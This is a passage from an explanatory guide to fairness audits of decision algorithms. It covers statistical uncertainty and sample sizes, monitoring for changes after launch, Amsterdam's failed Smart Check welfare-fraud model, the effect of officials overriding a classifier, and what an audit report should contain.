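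The estimates depend on the shape assumed for the line beyond the most lenient judges. If the last tenth of defendants are much more dangerous than the rest, a straight line will put the base rate too low. The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. It estimates only the misconduct that courts would have recorded, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the estimated rearrest rates will have the same bias.

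### Small groups

A measured rate is an estimate, and its standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. For a rate r measured on n people:

standard error = √(r(1 − r)/n)

Here n is the rate's denominator, so for the FPR it counts only people without the outcome. The standard error of the difference between two groups' rates is the square root of the sum of the two rates' squared standard errors.

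G's FPR of 0.36 was measured on 500 non-finishers, and H's FPR of 0.176 on 680. If the course's applicants are a sample from a larger pool, these rates have standard errors of 0.021 and 0.015. The gap of 18.4 percentage points then has a standard error of 2.6 points, and its 95 per cent confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 13 to 23 points. With a tenth as many applicants, the interval would run from about 2 to 34 points.

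The formula fails when a group has no errors, because it gives a standard error of zero. As a rule of thumb, if none of n people is a false positive, the true FPR could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 3 per cent for 100 people.

An auditor should work out the necessary sample before collecting it. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for the common measures. With equal numbers of people without the outcome in each group, the number needed per group to detect a gap of d between FPRs of r₁ and r₂ is:

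n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / d²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For a five-point gap between FPRs of 20 and 15 per cent, n is 7.84 × 0.2875/0.0025, or about 900. Half of G's applicants and 68 per cent of H's would not finish, so the auditor needs about 1,800 people from G and 1,320 from H.

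For the TPR, the 900 must be people *with* the outcome. If 1 per cent of claimants in each group are committing fraud, finding 900 of them takes about 90,000 random checks per group. Few agencies could do that, so an audit of rare fraud can usually detect only very large TPR gaps.

Allowing a tolerance also increases the number of people needed. To show that a true gap of five points exceeds a tolerance of two, the auditor has to detect a difference of three points, which takes about 2,500 people per group instead of 900. Singh and colleagues note that this kind of test suits an outside auditor who wants to prove a system unfair. A company that wants to prove its system fair should start from the opposite assumption, that the gap is too large, and look for evidence against it, because otherwise smaller audits would be easier to pass.

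Testing many subgroups creates false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent significance level and no real gaps, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64 per cent. The usual correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons, which in this example nearly doubles the sample each comparison needs. But skipping subgroups can hide real gaps. A Stanford study of 4 million job applications, covered in HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, found that a hiring tool can pass an audit overall while screening out Black and Asian candidates for particular roles. It is best to name the most important subgroups in advance and to treat any other gap as tentative until it has been checked on new data.

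### Changes after launch

Rates measured at launch can go out of date in two ways that look alike. The table compares two changes in G, with the threshold still at 0.5. In the first, a smaller share of applicants would finish, but the model scores finishers and non-finishers as before. In the second, the applicants are the same, but a software update raises a random quarter of the 0.2 scores to 0.5.

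| Rate for G | At launch | Lower base rate | Higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| FPR | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| PPV | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The PPV drops by a similar amount in both cases, so staff who watched only the share of admitted people who finish could not tell them apart. They would also need to watch the selection rate, which moves in opposite directions in the two cases. When the base rate falls, G stays at the same operating point but its scores are too high. An applicant who scores 0.5 now has only a 40 per cent chance of finishing, so the course should recalibrate the scores or raise the threshold. When the scores change, the operating point moves, and the course should fix the software update. Running the same old applications through each new version of the software would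 reveal a change in scoring before launch, but not a change in how people fill in their forms.

Error rates can't be measured until outcomes are known, so Narla proposes monitoring the gap in selection rates, which are available immediately. The method, called a cumulative sum, adds any part of the monthly gap above 0.11 to a running total and raises an alert when the total passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.13 would add 0.02 each month and set off the alert in the sixth month, although no single month's gap would look alarming. Narla tested this only on simulated changes. The method would also miss a growing gap in error rates that did not change selection rates.

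### Amsterdam's welfare-check trial

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair fraud model, but the model failed. Wrong labels, missing labels, small numbers and a changed population may all have contributed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the model, Smart Check, which scored welfare applications to decide which ones investigators should examine. Investigators could visit applicants' homes unannounced or require them to hand over bank statements, and more than half of investigations found nothing wrong.

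The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two weaknesses in these data. The city admitted that its label, "investigation worthy", was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

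The city wanted needless investigations to fall equally on each group, so it divided the number of people wrongly flagged in each group by the size of the whole group. This "false positive share" differs from the FPR. Lighthouse Reports published both for the first version of the model, and the base rates and TPRs below follow from its figures.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
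| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| FPR | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| PPV | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |
| TPR | 44% | 59% |

Non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged according to the city's measure, and 1.7 times as likely according to the FPR. The city's measure makes the gap look smaller because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group could be wrongly flagged. The measure has a clear purpose, but two groups can have equal shares of wrongly flagged applicants while innocent people in one group face a much higher risk of being flagged.

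In tests on recent applications, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data team changed the weight of each past case in training. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, it gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and it did the reverse among the other cases. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants then had about the same false positive share, but the gap in PPV grew. The gap in FPR between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, also grew.

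A council of welfare recipients and advocates had already called for the experiment to end, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023 and ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Its bias had also reversed, so that it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

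Lighthouse thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low because the training data contained a far higher share of cases worth investigating than real life does. The formulas support this. If 7 per cent of Dutch applicants had deserved investigation and the first model's error rates had stayed the same, it would have flagged 27 per cent of all Dutch applicants, and nearly nine in ten of those flags would have been wrong.

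The reversed bias is harder to explain and may be partly due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15 per cent of all applicants. A 22 per cent relative difference between the sexes would then be about three percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8, which is weak evidence of any bias. If the model wrongly flagged 30 per cent, the difference would be over six points, with a standard error of 2.3, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The new bias also resembles the caseworkers' own. City staff decided which flags were wrong, so some of the measured bias could have arisen because they judged the groups differently.

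In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with an algorithm that "contained enormous bias". The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing but accepted that the city could not be sure the model was not discriminating. Stopping was reasonable because the model had failed on accuracy as well as bias. But the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions had shown bias in its own test, and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that problem.

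### When officials override the classifier

A classifier's error rates are the final error rates only if officials always follow it. In Amsterdam, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an employee first checked whether a flagged application really deserved investigation, and other staff could still refer an application that the model had not flagged. Let a be the share of false positives that officials dismiss and b the share of true negatives that they add. Then:

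final FPR = FPR·(1 − a) + (1 − FPR)·b

The same formula gives the final TPR, with a and b measured among people who have the outcome. Officials improve the decisions if they dismiss more of the wrong flags than of the right ones, but they can create a gap between groups by using their discretion more often for one of them. Suppose the course's algorithm has equalised odds, with an FPR of 0.176 and a TPR of 0.5625 in both groups, and staff then give places to a random tenth of G's rejected applicants. G's FPR rises to 0.26 and its TPR to 0.61 while H's rates don't change, but an audit of the algorithm alone would still find equal rates.

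Research on real officials has not established a general rule for whether overrides raise or lower the rates. Arnold and colleagues cite five studies of people working alongside algorithms and describe the effects on racial disparities and accuracy as mixed. An institution therefore has to measure its own overrides by recording the algorithm's recommendation and the official's decision separately for every case.

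Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited seven stages of recruitment at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that uses a commercial platform to search for and shortlist candidates. The audit found that unequal outcomes can arise from the way software, staff discretion and poor data interact, so testing the model alone can miss them. The agency lacked key information about how the platform matched candidates to jobs.

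### What an audit report must contain

Privacy law need not prevent outsiders from checking the figures. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists sent their code to Amsterdam, where officials ran it on the real data and returned only totals. Whoever does the calculations, readers need the following to judge the result:

- **Scope:** the decision, the outcome that counts as positive, the population, the dates, the version of the model and the threshold. Amsterdam's public register still lists the fairness and accuracy advantages the city claimed for Smart Check before the pilot.
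- **Counts:** true and false positives and negatives for each group, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they care about.
- **Labels:** who decided the true outcomes, by what rule, and how often two reviewers agreed.
- **Missing outcomes:** how many there are in each group, and whether the auditor used a random sample, differences between officials or a model's predictions to estimate them.
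- **Uncertainty:** a confidence interval for every gap, the number of comparisons made, and the smallest gap the sample could reliably detect.
- **Final decisions:** error rates before and after officials step in, and the same rates for the process that the classifier replaced.
- **Effects on people:** what happens to someone wrongly selected or wrongly missed. For its advances model, DWP considers how long claimants wait for payment after a referral.
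- **Next check:** the date, the person responsible, and the size of gap that would make the institution stop using the system.
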